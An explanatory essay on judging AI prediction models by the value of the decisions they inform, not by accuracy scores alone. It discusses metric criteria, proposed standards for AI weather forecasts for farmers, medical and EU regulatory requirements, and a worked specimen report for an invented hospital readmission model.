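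| Clinical utility, such as net benefit | 3 | 3 |

Seventeen measures met both criteria and 14 met one. The F1 score, which is popular in machine learning, met neither. Its formula is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The F1 score ignores correct "no" calls, so it depends on which outcome the analyst calls the event. From the same table, Finley's F1 score is 0.37 for forecasting tornadoes and 0.98 for forecasting their absence. F1 can also fall when a model improves. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's calibration, its F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.76 while its net benefit held steady.

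Partial AUROC failed the second criterion. It covers only the part of the curve where, for example, the model catches at least 80% of cases. Whether such a minimum makes sense depends on how common the disease is. Suppose raising the share of cancers caught from 80% to 90% means wrongly flagging another 20% of healthy patients. If half of 1,000 patients have cancer, the change finds 50 more cancers and causes 100 more false alarms, or two for each extra cancer found. If 2% have cancer, it finds two more and causes 196 more false alarms, or 98 for each. The local AUROC that Cabitza and colleagues suggest could have a similar weakness, so their other suggestion, average net benefit, is safer.

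Van Calster and colleagues ask every study to report four things:

- AUROC.
- A calibration plot, which compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies. They prefer a smooth curve to a single number, because a number hides whether the model's risks are too high or too low.
- A measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve.
- A plot of the estimated risks, drawn separately for patients who had the event and those who didn't.

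The accuracy measures stay on the list because they help developers find faults. If the AUROC is low, the model may need better inputs. If calibration is poor, someone may need to adjust the model's probabilities or find out how the new patients differ from the old ones. Either fault can lower net benefit, but net benefit alone won't show which one is responsible. Doctors and patients, though, mainly need to know whether the model leads to better decisions. The Brier score is optional on this list, although Van Calster and colleagues find such overall scores useful for comparing models.

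The second criterion separates statistical measures from decision measures too sharply, since the Brier score is twice the average regret over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. This hardly affects the guidance, because few decisions involve thresholds spread that way. A bigger gap is that the guidance doesn't cover predictions of what would happen under each treatment, which the cancer center in the radiotherapy example lacked.

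### Weather forecasts that name a decision

AI has made weather forecasts for farmers cheap to produce, and governments that buy them often can't tell good ones from bad. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026) worry in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* that cheap, poor forecasts will drive out useful ones. In October 2026 they proposed four principles for evaluating forecasts before they go to large numbers of farmers.

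| Principle | What forecasters should do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Give independent evaluators enough detail to check the results | One group reports a 30% improvement over a weak baseline and wins against a better model that reports 5% over a strong one |
| Relevant evaluation | Compare the forecast with the other options, and report standard scores | A government pays for a model that beats the historical average by 30%, when free models beat it by 45% |
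| Out-of-sample skill | Test on data that played no part in training or choosing the model | A group picks its model's inputs by checking which work best on the test years |
| Decision relevance | Name a decision the forecast serves, and test whether users understand it | Farmers take a 90% chance of rain to mean heavy rain and prepare for floods |

One of their examples shows why the named decision matters. An agriculture minister wants to help farmers avoid harvesting in the rain, which can spoil the crop. The minister picks a leading global model with a low root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error in rainfall. But the model has a "drizzle" bias and often predicts a little rain on dry days. It forecasts more than twice as many wet days as occur, so farmers see few days when they could harvest.

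The RMSE can barely change even when a forecast becomes much less useful for deciding when to harvest. Suppose 10 of 30 days are wet, and the forecast is wrong by 8 mm on each of them. If the model gets every dry day right, its RMSE is 4.62 mm. If it instead predicts 0.5 mm on 12 of the 20 dry days, its RMSE rises only to 4.63 mm, but the number of days that look safe for harvesting falls from 20 to 8.

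Aitken and colleagues want forecasters to name at least one valuable decision that the forecast could change at the lead time they tested. For example, a forecast meant to guide seed choice has to arrive when farmers are buying seeds. If farmers will receive only a warning, the forecaster should test that warning, including the rule for when to send it.

Aitken and colleagues would let forecasters emphasize a measure designed around the farmers' decision, but would require them to report the usual scores too, such as the Brier score and AUROC for a yes-or-no event. They want this because a forecaster could otherwise pick whichever measure made the model look best.

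The proposal covers value less fully than accuracy. It doesn't specify how to judge the evidence that a forecast improves the named decision, so a forecast could meet the principles and still be worth little to farmers. Aitken and colleagues describe the proposal as a starting point, and someone would still have to train forecasters and certify their results.

### What current rules require

Existing rules put more weight on accuracy than on decision value. Medical researchers who follow the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a 2024 checklist for reporting prediction models, have to list every performance measure they used and give their reasons, explain how they chose any thresholds when developing a model, and report performance with confidence intervals. The checklist mentions clinical utility only as an example of what they might measure. In *TRIPOD statement*, a 2020 comparison of studies from before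 and after an earlier version of the checklist, the share using measures such as decision curves rose from 6% to 21%, though the later figure represents only seven studies.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and their instructions to state that level and the metrics used to measure it. The article doesn't specify the metrics, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting an AUROC without describing any decision the system informs. These requirements take effect in December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

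The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI medical devices in January 2025. In it, the agency asks developers how they set any thresholds, and suggests that tools for predicting a patient's outcome may need tests of calibration, discrimination or both. For AI that helps doctors interpret medical images, the main evidence is usually a study of how well doctors perform with and without the tool. Such a study can reveal more than a decision curve because it includes the mistakes doctors make when using the AI's advice. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months.

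In June, the FDA (2026) classified software that uses machine learning to take measurements from medical images. The binding federal rule, published online in the eCFR, lists error metrics, sensitivity, specificity and predictive value as examples of suitable measures. This is reasonable for software that measures, say, the size of an organ, because doctors may use the same measurement for many different decisions.

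The consequences of errors may matter more with generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the agency's idea of assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, which represents businesses that make and use these devices, also asked for changes to the details.

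Benchmarks for AI forecasters also put accuracy first. Metaculus compares bots and people by log score in FutureEval. Prophet Arena adds simulated betting returns to the Brier score, but a bettor's threshold is the market price, so the returns don't show how useful the forecasts are to a ministry that should act at a 5% probability. Both already have the forecasts and outcomes needed to publish average regret for thresholds between, say, 1% and 10%.

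### A specimen report

The example below follows the STRATOS list and also names the decision, as Aitken and colleagues ask. It describes an invented AI model that estimates a diabetes patient's chance of returning to the hospital within 30 days. *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission* (2026) describes decision curves for a real model of this kind, at thresholds from 1% to 30%.

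| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Headline | At a 10% threshold, replacing the current rule with the model saves $24,000 per 1,000 patients, after paying for visits |
| Decision | Whether to send a nurse to a patient's home soon after discharge |
| Alternatives | Visit everyone, visit no one, or follow the current rule of visiting patients who had another hospital stay in the past six months |
| Thresholds | 5% to 20%, set before the test |
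| Test data | 1,000 patients at three hospitals that made no home visits and supplied no training data; 120 returned |
| AUROC | 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.82) |
| Brier score | 0.093, compared with 0.106 for always stating the base rate |

The next table shows the calibration and the spread of risks. The model slightly understates the risk, since its probabilities imply 112 returns instead of 120.

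| Stated risk | Patients | Returned | Did not return | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 400 | 12 | 388 | 3% |
| 8% | 300 | 27 | 273 | 9% |
| 18% | 200 | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| 40% | 100 | 41 | 59 | 41% |

The value curve, written as a table, gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients. The current rule would have sent nurses to 250 of these patients, 60 of whom returned.

| Threshold | Model | Visit everyone | Current rule | Visit no one |
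|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82 | 74 | 50 | 0 |
| 10% | 57 | 22 | 39 | 0 |
| 15% | 42 | −35 | 26 | 0 |
| 20% | 26 | −100 | 13 | 0 |

The model does best at all four thresholds, but at 5% it is only a little better than visiting everyone.

The thresholds depend on assumptions about costs and about how well visits work. A visit costs $150, a return to the hospital costs $15,000, and visits prevent 10% of returns. Visiting someone who would otherwise return saves $1,500 in hospital costs on average, so a visit is worth its $150 cost when the patient's chance of returning is above 10%. If visits prevented 20% of returns, the threshold would be 5%, and if they prevented 5%, it would be 20%. The report assumes that visits work equally well for everyone, although the sickest patients may return even if a nurse visits.

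The $15,000 includes only what the hospital and insurers pay. Adding another $15,000 for the harm to the patient would lower the threshold from 10% to 5%, at which point visiting everyone becomes a serious alternative.

At a 10% threshold, using the model would mean 300 visits per 1,000 patients, 50 more than under the current rule. If nurses could make only 100, visiting the highest-risk group would have a net benefit of 34, less than the current rule achieves with 250 visits.

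All these figures are calculated value, based on the assumption that nurses visit every patient the model flags and nobody else. The hospital would need a trial to find out whether nurses do this and whether fewer patients return.
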